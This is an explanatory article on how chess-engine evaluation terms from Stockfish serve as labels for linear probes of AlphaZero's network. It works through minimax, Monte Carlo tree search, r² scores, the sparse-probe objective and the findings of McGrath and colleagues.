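# Chess-engine evaluation terms as concept labels for probing game-playing networks

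## Chess engines, self-taught networks and probes

Chess-engine evaluation terms are the separate scores that a chess program adds together to judge a position, such as scores for material (the pieces each side still has), mobility and king safety. Programmers wrote them to help engines win games, but researchers who study the insides of neural networks also use them as labels. They have an engine score many thousands of positions for, say, king safety, then test whether a small statistical model, called a probe, can predict those scores from the numbers inside a separate neural network that learned chess by itself. A good prediction is some evidence that the network has learned something like the engine's measure of king safety. The strength of that evidence is harder to judge and depends on how engines, self-taught networks and probes work.

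### Search and evaluation

A chess engine searches through possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this split between a search function and an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same design.

An engine needs both search and evaluation, as Klein (2022) shows in *Neural Networks for Chess* with an old attacking pattern called the Greek gift. Material is equal and White has perhaps a little more space, so at a glance White seems to have a small edge. But White can sacrifice a bishop on h7, draw out the black king and check it with a knight. A few moves later, every line ends in checkmate or a large gain of material for White. Those later positions are easy to score, and the engine works back from their scores to the starting position,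 assuming that it will choose the highest-scoring move on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the lowest-scoring move on theirs. This procedure is called minimax. Alpha-beta pruning refines it by skipping branches that cannot change the result. Plaat calculates that, in the best case, an engine facing a million end positions has to examine only about a thousand.

An engine usually has to stop searching before the game ends and judge an unfinished position. For decades, programmers wrote that judgement by hand as a weighted sum of features. Plaat points out that they often optimized it for speed even when this made it less accurate, since slower judgement leaves less time for search. They also left captures and other tactics to the search. In a typical engine, the sum is reliable only in "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks pending, so the engine plays out any exchanges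 before applying it.

Writing such a function is slow, and the Deep Blue team spent years on theirs. Some chess knowledge is also very hard to write down. Klein retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder. Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player what was wrong with a bad move that Shredder kept making, hoping to turn the answer into code, but the player could only say that one just doesn't play like that. A handcrafted evaluation therefore contains only the chess knowledge that someone managed to put into words and then into a formula.

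### A network that learns its own evaluation

The alternative is to let a program learn its evaluation. Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind built the best-known example, AlphaZero, and described it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They gave it the rules of chess but no other knowledge of the game.

AlphaZero's network receives the board as a stack of planes, each an 8-by-8 grid of numbers. Twelve planes show where the pieces are, one for each type of piece on each side. The plane for the knights of the side to move, for example, has a 1 on each square where one stands and a 0 everywhere else. Two more planes record repetitions. The network gets these fourteen planes for the current position and each of the seven before it, plus seven planes for castling rights, move counts and the side to move. That makes 119 planes,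 none of which encodes mobility or safety.

The planes then pass through a stack of layers. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines a version with 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 for the whole board. Each block copies its input and adds something computed from neighbouring squares. Information therefore travels across the board in short steps, and the network needs several blocks to detect that a bishop in one corner attacks a piece in the opposite corner.

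After the last block, the network splits into two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible move. The value head gives the expected result of the game as a number from −1 (a loss for the side to move) to 1 (a win).

AlphaZero combines these outputs with a search of its own, Monte Carlo tree search. Each round of the search starts from the position on the board and follows one promising move after another until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once, and the result goes back along the path to update the running averages. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, written for an open-source engine on the same plan, gives the rule for choosing which move to follow: take the one with the highest

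Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average value the search has found so far after playing the move, P is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, N_total is the number of visits to the position where the move is played, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited the position 100 times. A move with probability 0.5 and 49 visits gets a bonus of 0.1. A move with probability 0.1 and one visit gets a bonus of 0.5, so the search will probably try it again soon unless its Q is much lower.

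Training is a loop around this search. The network starts with random parameters and plays both sides of a game, with 800 rounds of search per move. Every finished game yields a result z (−1, 0 or 1), and every move in it yields a set of proportions π, the share of visits that the search gave to each option. Silver and colleagues then adjust the parameters θ to make this quantity small:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

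The first part grows as the value head's forecast v differs more from the actual result. The second grows as the policy head's probabilities p differ more from the proportions the search arrived at, and the third (whose c is a different constant) discourages large parameters. The search usually plays a little better than the network alone, so the network has a slightly stronger player to imitate, and the next games are better than the last. The chess run took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips and used 44 million games.

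The 2017 version of AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a leading open-source engine with a handcrafted evaluation, and lost none. It searched about 80 thousand positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, so much of its strength must have come from better judgement of each position and of which moves to search. Researchers later used Stockfish 8's evaluation terms to find out what AlphaZero's network had learned.

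Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), the open counterpart of AlphaZero, also comes up often in this research. It trains in the same way as AlphaZero, but on games from many volunteers' computers. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, it switched in 2022 from AlphaZero's type of network to transformers, the type behind large language models.

NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", is a small network that replaces the evaluation in a conventional engine and leaves the alpha-beta search in place. It came from shogi (Japanese chess). It is fast enough for an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only part of its computation.

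Stockfish's developers added a neural-network evaluation, NNUE, in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of more than 80 Elo points in playing strength from a network trained on the engine's evaluations of millions of positions. For a few years users could choose between the network and the older handcrafted evaluation. The developers removed the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, so anyone who wants its terms as labels has to use an earlier version. The current version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026 with a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored.

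### Activations, linear probes and r²

A network's activations at a layer are the numbers it computes there for a given input. AlphaZero has 16,384 of them after each block, all unlabeled. A researcher can test whether they carry information about king safety by training a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a king-safety score from the activations. The network itself is left unchanged. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) applied this method to Stockfish's NNUE in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. They reasoned that the better the probe predicts, the more information about the concept the layer carries.

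The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Training finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to the labels. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful model might compute king safety from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

In a toy example of the arithmetic, a network has only two activations. A probe fitted on other positions gives the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of −1, with a constant of 0. Each of four new positions has an engine's king-safety score as its label.

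| Position | Activations | Engine label | Probe's prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (3, 1) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C | (0, 3) | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| D | (2, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 4. To tell whether that is good, compare the probe with a lazy rival that ignores the network and always guesses the average label, which here is 1. The rival misses by 1, 3, 3 and 1, and its squared errors add up to 20. The standard score, r², is one minus the ratio of the two sums:

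r² = 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

For concepts with numerical values, McGrath and colleagues score a probe by how much of the variation in the labels it accounts for, so a score of 0.8 means 80%. A perfect probe scores 1, a baseline that always predicts the average label scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the baseline scores below 0. For yes-or-no concepts, they use the share of correct answers, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

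The score depends on the positions as well as on the probe. If the four labels had been closer together, so that the rival's squared errors added up to 5, the same four misses would have given an r² of only 0.2. An r² for king safety in sharp middlegames is therefore not directly comparable to one in quiet endgames.

The probe must also be tested on positions it has never seen, because only those results show that it found a pattern. A real probe has up to 16,384 weights, and with only a few hundred training positions it could match almost any labels exactly, even random ones.

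A low score for a linear probe means that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the label poorly, but the activations may still contain the information. Suppose four positions have activations (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the label is 1 when exactly one of the two activations is 1, and 0 otherwise. The activations fully determine the label, yet the best linear probe predicts 0.5 for every position, for an r² of 0.

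### Why the labels come from an engine

Probing requires concept labels, and it is far from obvious where they should come from for a self-taught network. A network that sorts photographs learns from categories that people chose, so finding traces of those categories inside it is not very surprising. McGrath and colleagues picked AlphaZero because it never saw a human game or a human comment on one. If something like king safety turns up inside it, the idea probably comes more from chess itself than from the people who play it. But the training data also contains no definition of king safety, so a researcher who asks whether the network represents it has to bring a definition from outside.

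Grandmasters could label positions by scoring them by hand, but a probe needs tens of thousands of labelled positions. The scores would probably also be inconsistent, given that the strong player couldn't explain Shredder's bad move.

A chess engine with a handcrafted evaluation can supply concept labels for probing. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function, fixed in advance, that turns a position into a number. It can be simple, such as "1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, otherwise 0", or complex, such as a mobility score. Stockfish 8 contains about a dozen complex functions, which programmers wrote, tested and tuned over years. These functions can label any number of positions with very little computation, and they always give the same position the same score. A researcher can therefore automate the procedure and probe for every concept,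 at every layer, at many stages of training.

Stockfish 8's evaluation terms are convenient labels, but the choice of engine is arbitrary, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would give different numbers, and none of them would exactly match a grandmaster's assessment. The programmers also weren't trying to describe concepts such as king safety well. They kept formulas that were quick to compute and won games when combined with a deep search.

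This makes any probe score hard to interpret. If a probe predicts Stockfish's king-safety term badly, the network may not detect danger around the king, or it may evaluate that danger differently from Stockfish 8, and perhaps better, since it won their match. If the probe predicts the term well, the activations contain something that correlates with the formula, which could be an idea of king safety or another quantity that tends to vary with it. Either way, the score describes a relation between two programs, and any claim about what the network understands about chess needs a separate argument.

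## How Stockfish turns a position into labels

Stockfish 8 needs no search to produce labels. It runs its handcrafted evaluation once on a position and reports the value of each term.

The formulas are in the engine's source code. Debian archives the code of Stockfish 12, which came out in 2020 and still has the handcrafted evaluation. A comment there calls the function that prints the separate terms "useful for debugging", so researchers are using a tool built for developers. The constants differ a little between versions. In version 12, a knight, bishop, rook and queen near the enemy king have attack weights of 81, 52, 44 and 10. In Docs.rs' *pleco_engine 0.1.6*, a translation of an older Stockfish evaluation into another programming language, the weights are 78, 56, 45 and 11. Version 12 is therefore a good guide to how version 8's labels work, but not to their exact values.

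McGrath and colleagues took thirteen terms from version 8.

| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | The pieces on the board, each with a preset value |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as a bonus for two bishops against a bishop and a knight |
| Pawns | Pawn structure: isolated, doubled, connected, blocked or weak pawns |
| Knights | Placement, such as a bonus for an advanced square that a pawn protects |
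| Bishops | Placement, such as a penalty for pawns on squares of the bishop's colour |
| Rooks | Placement, such as a bonus for a file without pawns |
| Queens | Placement, such as a penalty if an enemy piece is lined up against the queen behind another piece |
| Mobility | How many squares the pieces attack |
| King safety | Enemy pieces attacking near the king, and the pawns that shelter it |
| Threats | Attacks on enemy pieces, undefended pieces, and safe pawn moves that would attack something |
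| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop, with a larger bonus the closer they are to promotion |
| Space | Safe squares behind the front line on the four central files |
| Total | All of the above together |

In Stockfish 12, the material term includes a bonus or penalty for the square each piece stands on, so a knight move can change the material score without any capture. McGrath and colleagues also wrote their own plain material count, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

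### Middlegame and endgame values

An exposed king is a serious problem while the queens are on the board and often an asset after they are gone. Stockfish allows for this by giving a term two values, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and blending them. The weights depend on the phase of the game, a number that runs from 128 with most of the pieces still on the board to 0 with few left. If a term is worth 80 in the middlegame and 20 in the endgame, then at phase 96 the blended value is

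(80 × 96 + 20 × 32) / 128 = 65.

The phase depends on the total value of the pieces other than pawns. In the forum discussion *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit*, Eelco de Groot explains that it changes linearly between an upper and a lower limit. At the time, the limits were 15,258 and 3,915 in the engine's internal units, so phase 96 corresponds to a total of about 12,400.

### From thirteen terms to 93 labels

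The evaluation scores most terms separately for White and Black, then subtracts one score from the other. A University of Vermont page reproduces a version of the code that scores a position, flips the colours, scores it again and takes the difference.

A term can therefore supply nine labels, because it can have White, Black and difference versions, each with a middlegame, an endgame and a blended ("phased") value. McGrath and colleagues count 93 labels for thirteen terms, rather than the 117 that nine per term would give. The difference would be explained if nine terms have all nine labels and the other four (probably material, imbalance, pawns and total) have only the three difference labels (9 × 9 + 4 × 3 = 93).

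Many of these labels are nearly redundant. Four of the nine mobility labels are White's and Black's middlegame and endgame values, and the other five can be calculated from those four and the phase. By the same count, 42 numbers and the phase determine almost all 93 labels. Good scores on dozens of engine labels may therefore represent far fewer separate findings. In version 12, the endgame value of space is always zero, and r² is undefined for a label that never varies. McGrath and colleagues concentrate on the phased differences, which leaves thirteen labels.

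McGrath and colleagues also had to adapt the labels to AlphaZero by replacing "White" and "Black" with "mine" and "opponent". Stockfish reports its terms from White's point of view, whereas AlphaZero always receives the board from the point of view of the side to move. Suppose White is to move and has a mobility advantage of 34. Swapping the two sides completely, so that Black is to move and has the advantage, leaves AlphaZero's piece planes unchanged but changes White's mobility minus Black's from 34 to −34. A linear probe given only those planes would have to predict the same value for both positions, and the best such value would be 0.

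### Inside mobility

Version 12 computes mobility in three steps. First it marks the squares that count for a side. It leaves out squares that enemy pawns attack, squares that hold the side's own king or queen, squares with its own pawns if these are blocked or still on their second or third rank, and squares with any piece that shields its king from an attack. Then it counts how many of the marked squares each knight, bishop, rook and queen attacks. Finally it looks up each count in a table for that type of piece and adds up the results. This is the table for knights:

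| Squares | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegame | −62 | −53 | −12 | −4 | 3 | 13 | 22 | 28 | 33 |
| Endgame | −81 | −56 | −31 | −16 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 20 | 25 |

In the middlegame, attacking a second square adds 41 points to a knight's score, while attacking an eighth adds only 5. Rook scores depend far more on the phase. A rook that attacks fourteen squares gets 62 points in the middlegame and 172 in the endgame.

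The count also differs from the number of legal moves. For a knight, it normally includes a square occupied by a friendly rook that the knight protects, although the knight cannot move there. It excludes an empty square guarded by an enemy pawn, even if the knight can legally move to it. For bishops and rooks, it includes squares behind a queen, although the queen blocks the way.

### Inside king safety

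King safety starts with a score for the pawns sheltering the king and the enemy pawns advancing on it. Stockfish 12 then adds up a quantity called king danger and converts it into a penalty.

The engine multiplies the number of enemy pieces attacking the area around the king by the sum of their weights, so attackers add more danger together than they would separately. One knight contributes 81, but two contribute 2 × 162 = 324. Each poorly defended square near the king adds another 185. If the enemy queen can give a check without being captured, that adds 772, or 1,119 if it can do so from several squares. The engine subtracts 873 if the enemy has no queen and 100 if a knight helps to defend the king. It also adds the enemy's advantage in middlegame mobility, so this label depends partly on the mobility label.

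If the danger is 100 or less, there is no penalty. Above that, the engine subtracts danger²/4096 from the middlegame value and danger/16 from the endgame value, and rounds both down.

| King danger | Middlegame penalty | Endgame penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 61 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 244 | 62 |
| 2,000 | 976 | 125 |

Doubling the danger roughly quadruples the middlegame penalty. A linear probe will fit this label closely only if some of the network's activations rise along a similar curve, so the probe could score lower on a network that represents danger on a linear scale.

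The exact curve has changed over the years. The Chessprogramming wiki gives a table from an older Stockfish formula that also climbs ever faster but stops at 500 centipawns, or five pawns. Until May 2017, king danger affected only the middlegame value, according to the developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20170518-0119* (2017). Version 8 predates that change, so its endgame label for king safety presumably leaves out the attack on the king.

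### One position by hand

Suppose White has a king on g1, a knight on d4 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on c8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. A reader can work out most of Stockfish 12's labels for this position by hand in a few minutes.

The knight attacks eight squares, but e6 does not count toward its mobility because a black pawn guards it. The remaining seven squares give the knight a mobility score of 28 in the middlegame and 20 in the endgame. The bishop attacks seven squares, but h3 does not count because of a white pawn. The remaining six give the bishop 55 in the middlegame and 54 in the endgame.

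The knights term scores placement and excludes mobility. White's knight gets no bonus and loses 8 and 9 points for each step from its own king. It is three steps away, so the term comes to −24 and −27. The bishop loses 6 and 9 points for each of the four steps from its king, and another 6 and 14 because two of its side's pawns stand on squares of its colour. Its total is −30 and −50.

Neither side attacks an enemy piece, but the threats term also gives a side 7 points for each square where it restricts the other side's pieces. White gets these points for f5 and h3, and Black for e6 and f5.

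For king safety, the two pawn shelters are mirror images and cancel out. Without queens, the danger to either king stays far below 100, so it adds no penalty. The only remaining term is a middlegame penalty of 8 for each attacked square on a king's side of the board. Black's bishop attacks three such squares and White's knight attacks two, so White scores 8 points lower.

| Term | White (middlegame, endgame) | Black (middlegame, endgame) | Difference (middlegame, endgame) |
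|---|---|---|---|
| Knights | −24, −27 | 0, 0 | −24, −27 |
| Bishops | 0, 0 | −30, −50 | 30, 50 |
| Mobility | 28, 20 | 55, 54 | −27, −34 |
| Threats | 14, 14 | 14, 14 | 0, 0 |
| King safety | equal shelter, −24, 0 | equal shelter, −16, 0 | −8, 0 |

The terms for rooks, queens, passed pawns and space are all zero, and the difference in the pawns term is also zero because the pawn structures match. Material and imbalance depend on further tables of piece values. Each side has 6 points of material by the plain count of McGrath and colleagues.

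With so few pieces left, the phase is 0, and the phased labels equal the endgame values. The phased mobility difference is −34 from White's point of view, so AlphaZero's probe would have to predict −34 if White is to move and 34 if Black is.

A single term can match a player's judgement only loosely. The bishop's placement counts 50 points against Black and its mobility counts 54 points for Black, while a player would probably just call it a decent bishop.

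### Where the total stops being a sum

Stockfish adds up the middlegame values of all the terms, and separately the endgame values. Both totals are plain sums at this stage, although many of the terms have thresholds or caps inside them. The space term, for instance, drops to zero once the players have exchanged enough pieces, such as both queens. The passed-pawn bonus depends on how far away the kings are, but counts any distance above five squares as five.

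Version 12 then corrects the sums as a whole. It shrinks an advantage that looks hard to convert into a win, for example because there are few pawns or they all stand on one side of the board. It also scales down the endgame value in types of ending that are often drawn. The best-known is the ending in which each side has only a king, pawns and one bishop, and the bishops move on squares of opposite colours. If the corrected endgame value is 160 in White's favour and White has no passed pawn, the engine multiplies it by 18/64, which leaves 45. Sixteen extra points of mobility would add only 4.5 to the total in that position, so the effect of a label on the evaluation depends on what else is on the board.

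If one side is far enough ahead after Stockfish 12 scores material, imbalance and pawns, the engine skips the remaining terms and prints them as zeros. It prints no terms at all if the side to move is in check.

### Weights tuned to win games

The developers judged all of these numbers by game results. Stockfish's announcement of NNUE describes the old evaluation as the work of experts, tested and tuned with Fishtest, a system that plays large numbers of games between versions of the engine on volunteers' computers.

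Some weights came from automated searches over many numbers at once. Softpedia's *What's new in Stockfish Chess Engine 19062709 Development* describes an August 2018 change to the values of pawns and pieces. One contributor first ran a "massive non-linear tuning". Two others then noticed that, except for pawns, the tuned corrections lay almost on a straight line, and incorporated them into the existing formula.

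In May 2017, for example, Stockfish's developers began counting a fraction of king danger in the endgame as well as the middlegame. Their stated reason was that counting it only in the middlegame let unrelated trades distort the evaluation. Suppose an attack on the king is worth 200 in the middlegame and nothing in the endgame. At phase 96, the attack adds 150 to the evaluation. If an even exchange on the far side of the board lowers the phase to 80, the attack adds only 125, so the attacking side appears to lose 25 points although nothing near the king has changed.

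Tuning also adjusts the weights together. If one term overrates active pieces, a lower weight on another term can compensate, and the engine will play just as well. A term can therefore be a poor measure of the concept it is named after even if it is useful in the sum.

### Why researchers still use version 8

The developer mcostalba announced Stockfish 8 on 1 November 2016 (*Stockfish 8 official*, 2016), and AlphaZero played a match against it in 2017. The handcrafted evaluation kept improving after that. The notes for version 11 list hundreds of improvements, including changes to king attacks and to the transition between middlegame and endgame. According to the Stockfish blog, version 11 was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero.

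NNUE became the main evaluation with version 12 in 2020, and the developers stopped working on the handcrafted one. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their reasons for deleting it. They had hoped that the old code would provide ideas for the network or the search, but it never did, and it took up about a quarter of the program. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by about 2 Elo points. The clean-up that followed is dated 13 July 2023 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619*, 2023).

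Versions 12 to 16 therefore probably provide better handcrafted labels than version 8, since they contain a later evaluation that the developers considered "probably the best of its class". McGrath and colleagues chose version 8 because much had been written about how its play differed from AlphaZero's, above all by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan in their book *Game Changer* (2019). Using the same version for labels let them relate their probes to those observations.

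Stockfish's king-safety formula changed between versions, so a network's probe score on version 12's term is weak evidence of whether it does better or worse than AlphaZero did on version 8's. Researchers who want to extend the AlphaZero results therefore have good reason to keep version 8's labels, though the last version before the deletion would be better for anyone who wants the strongest handcrafted measure of king safety.

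## How the AlphaZero study trained probes on engine labels

McGrath and colleagues posted their study of AlphaZero as a preprint in November 2021 and published a revised version in *PNAS* a year later. Both versions describe a network whose design dates from 2017, so the results are now of historical interest, but later studies of chess networks have borrowed much of the method.

For the study, the researchers retrained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps. Each step adjusted the parameters using 4,096 positions from recent self-play games. After every 1,000 steps, they switched self-play to the updated network and saved a copy of it, called a checkpoint. The checkpoints let them probe the same network at many levels of skill, from beginner to expert.

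### Positions and labels

McGrath and colleagues picked 100,000 human games at random from ChessBase, a large chess database, and computed the labels and AlphaZero's activations for every position in them. They removed duplicates, then drew 100,000 positions for training the probes, 30,000 for choosing settings and 30,000 for the final test.

The AlphaZero study sampled positions individually instead of keeping whole games together. This creates a small risk that a test position is nearly the same as one in the training set, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by only one move. But 100,000 games of about 40 moves a side contain roughly 8 million positions, and a sample of 160,000 averages fewer than two per game, so neighbouring pairs should be uncommon.

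The researchers added 116 detectors of their own to the 93 Stockfish labels. Most detect something much more specific than an engine term measures. One checks whether the side to move is in check, another whether it can capture the enemy queen, and another whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. Others detect forks, pins and contested files, and many concern pawn structure.

For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Some concepts are so rare that this balancing left fewer than 100,000 training positions, and the smallest set had 50,363. Near-duplicates are a greater risk for these rare concepts, because a rare pin that lasts three moves can supply several almost identical positives.

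Balancing also affects what a score means in practice. Suppose that one position in 50 contains a mate threat, and that a probe is right 95% of the time whether or not there is one. On the balanced test it scores 0.9 after rescaling. In 1,000 ordinary positions, it would flag 19 of the 20 with a threat and 49 of the 980 without one, so most of the positions it flagged would not contain a threat.

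### The sparse probe

For a concept with numerical values, the linear probe predicts w·z + b, where z stands for the activations at one layer, w for their weights and b for the constant. McGrath and colleagues choose w and b to minimize

(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ (Σᵢ |wᵢ| + |b|),

where N is the number of training positions and cₙ is the label of position n. The first part is the average squared error. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows with the absolute size of the weights, and λ sets how much it counts.

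For yes-or-no concepts, the probe passes the same weighted sum through the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The researchers still used squared error, although logistic regression normally uses a different measure of error.

Even with 100,000 training positions, the probe has only about six for each of its 16,384 weights, so it could still fit chance patterns in the sample. The L1 penalty reduces that risk by setting many weights to exactly zero, which makes the probe sparse. A weight becomes nonzero only if that reduces the error faster than it increases the penalty, so activations weakly related to the concept get zero weight. The researchers tried λ values of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for numerical concepts, and 0.01 and 0.1 for the others. They chose one for each probe using the positions set aside for choosing settings. The main text of the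 *PNAS* version gives the same objective but omits these values.

Sparsity has a cost when the information about a concept lies in many activations. Suppose a label has a variance of 1 and depends equally on n independent activations, each also with a variance of 1. The correct weight for each activation is 1/√n. With unlimited data, the penalty lowers every weight by λ/2, which leaves

r² = 1 − nλ²/4.

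| Activations that carry the label | r² with λ = 0.003 | r² with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 16,384 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

All the information is present and linear in every row, but the score falls as the information spreads out. The reduction in score also depends on the label's units. If the label's variance is a quarter as large, the reduction is four times as large, and the 0.96 becomes 0.85.

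Concepts that involve the whole board are the most susceptible to this effect. Each square has its own activations, so evidence from all over the board starts out spread across many of them. A sparse probe can use that evidence with few nonzero weights only if the network has already combined it into a few activations.

The penalty may explain an odd result for the plain piece count. McGrath and colleagues could easily predict either side's count from every layer at every checkpoint, and even from the input. But the difference between the two counts became predictable only after training, and more so in deeper layers. In principle, the difference should be just as easy to predict, since subtracting one probe's weights from the other's gives a probe for it.

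To count one side's material exactly from the input, a probe needs a weight of 1 for a pawn on each of 48 squares, and weights of 3, 3, 5 and 9 for the other pieces on each of 64 squares. These weights add up to 1,328, so with λ = 0.003 the penalty is about 4. If the count has a variance of 100 across the positions, always guessing the average gives a squared error of 100, so the exact probe has a much lower total of error and penalty. Computing the difference in material requires weights for both sides, which raises the penalty to about 8. But material is close to level in most positions from human games. If the difference has a variance of 4, guessing the average gives a total of only 4, which is lower than the exact probe's 8. The fitting procedure will then produce an inexact probe, unless the network has combined the counts in a few activations.

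### Plots of what, when and where

The researchers trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer and checkpoint they examined. With 209 concepts, 20 blocks and the input, that comes to 4,389 probes per checkpoint. They show each concept's scores in a "what–when–where plot", with training steps on one axis, layers on the other and the score as the height.

Each plot covers the network's layers and training steps, so it shows where in the trained network a concept becomes easy to predict and when in training that happened. Layer 0 is the raw input and step 0 is an untrained network, so the results there also serve as baselines.

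Probe scores can be compared across training steps only because every checkpoint receives the same human positions. Early in training, AlphaZero plays almost at random and leaves pieces to be captured, so material differences in its own games are large, while its later games are much closer. Because r² depends on how much the labels vary, a probe's score on positions from those games could change between checkpoints even if the network still represented material in the same way. With the positions, labels and probe training procedure fixed, McGrath and colleagues can attribute any change in the score to the activations.

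A probe's score might rise a little from one layer to the next because the activations are larger, even if the information is no clearer. If a later layer represented a concept in the same way but with numbers twice as large, a probe could make the same predictions with weights half as large, which would halve the penalty. Rescaling the activations before fitting the probes would remove this effect.

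### What becomes decodable, and when

The probes had one of their clearest successes with the total Stockfish score. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues report an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, from 64,000 training steps onward. An r² of 0.75 means the probe's typical error is about half what it would be if it always guessed the average. The r² is very low early in training, starts to climb after 16,000 steps and levels off at about 128,000. The *PNAS* version plots the results for the total score, but its main text does not give the 0.75 figure.

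Many other concepts follow a similar pattern. Until about 32,000 training steps, their scores are low in every block. After that point in training, scores rise steeply over the first blocks and typically level off by block 10. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the computations relevant to these concepts finish fairly early in the network, and that later blocks choose moves or compute features that the 209 concepts do not cover.

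The games between checkpoints are a rough check on this timing. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the co-authors, assessed them before seeing the study's other results. He thought the network had only a crude grasp of material at 16,000 steps and a solid one at 32,000. The 32,000-step network won all 100 games against the 16,000-step one. Kramnik saw king safety as the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, and thought it improved further by 128,000. This is one expert's reading of games from a single training run, but it places much of the progress in the period when the probe scores climb.

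Probes for check, for capturing the queen and for the engine's threats term improve over several blocks. This fits the network's design, which moves information across the board in short steps. The mate-threat probe keeps improving through the whole network. It can succeed only if the activations reflect what the opponent could do next, and McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the search. They note that training encourages this because the policy head must imitate search results.

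But this ability probably doesn't require training a policy head. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson found that Stockfish's NNUE, which has no policy head, also recognizes forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without searching.

### Scores that fall

A few concepts become easier to predict and then harder again. According to McGrath and colleagues, linear probes on AlphaZero predict Stockfish's threats term better at first, then worse, as the network gets stronger. Imbalance, the term for combinations of pieces, remains predictable from early layers but becomes less predictable from later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

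The imbalance plot has the caption "material imbalance" in the preprint but "material score" in *PNAS*, where the plot next to it has the same caption. The preprint's caption is probably right, because according to the *PNAS* text, a probe can predict imbalance from early layers but not from the last one. If the *PNAS* caption is correct, a probe's ability to predict material score also falls in later layers.

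McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations for these declines. The later layers may discard the information, or they may store it in a nonlinear form that a linear probe cannot use. Information copied from block to block persists until a later block cancels or obscures it, so it would not disappear on its own. Discarding it could help the network if neither output needs it, and the researchers' separate regression of the value head does give imbalance almost no weight. Discarding is therefore the more plausible explanation for imbalance, though a nonlinear probe would test this more directly. Because of the sparse penalty, the declines could also occur if the information remains linear but spreads over more activations.

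The training schedule may also partly explain when the decline occurs. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, drops to a tenth of its value after 100,000 steps, so a change in the representation at that point does not necessarily mean that the network had just learned something about chess.

### Scores that never rise

The probes fail to decode some pawn concepts at any layer or checkpoint, and the threats term scores fairly low even at its best. McGrath and colleagues consider several explanations for low scores. The network may lack the concept, it may weight the same features differently from Stockfish, or the information may be spread so widely over the board that a sparse probe misses it.

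For threats, the researchers suspect that the probe is at least partly responsible for the poor result, because the probe does well on more specific threats, such as a queen capture or a mate in one. The network evidently has much of the information needed for a threats score. But this also fits the second explanation, since a network can detect the same threats as Stockfish and weight them differently.

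Pálsson and Björnsson's results give that second explanation some support. They used ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the weights. In the example with n activations, it shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so spreading the information out causes no additional loss. They still found generally low scores for threats and king safety in Stockfish's NNUE. They think the network has found a better way to judge king safety than the handcrafted formula. The comparison is only suggestive, because NNUE is much smaller than AlphaZero's network and compresses its information heavily.

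Some of the pawn detectors are very narrow. One applies only when each side has exactly one bishop, and compares how many pawns each side has on squares of the opposite colour to the enemy bishop's. The squares to count depend on which bishop is left, and a weighted sum of piece positions cannot change which squares it counts. A linear probe can therefore predict such a label well only if the network has already done most of the calculation. A low score may just mean that this exact count was not useful to the network, which might still represent which pawns a bishop can attack.

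### A second training run

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second AlphaZero network that started from different random parameters. The plots were much the same, so the main patterns are unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

The agreement is more striking because AlphaZero's opening preferences varied so much between runs. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four trained networks gave about 90% probability to one reply, the Berlin defence. The other two gave nearly as much to a different reply, a pawn move that many players consider equally good. Networks that favour different opening moves can apparently develop similar information about material, threats and king safety. The repeat provides less evidence about the effects of choices that both runs shared, such as the architecture, the human positions and the form of the probe.

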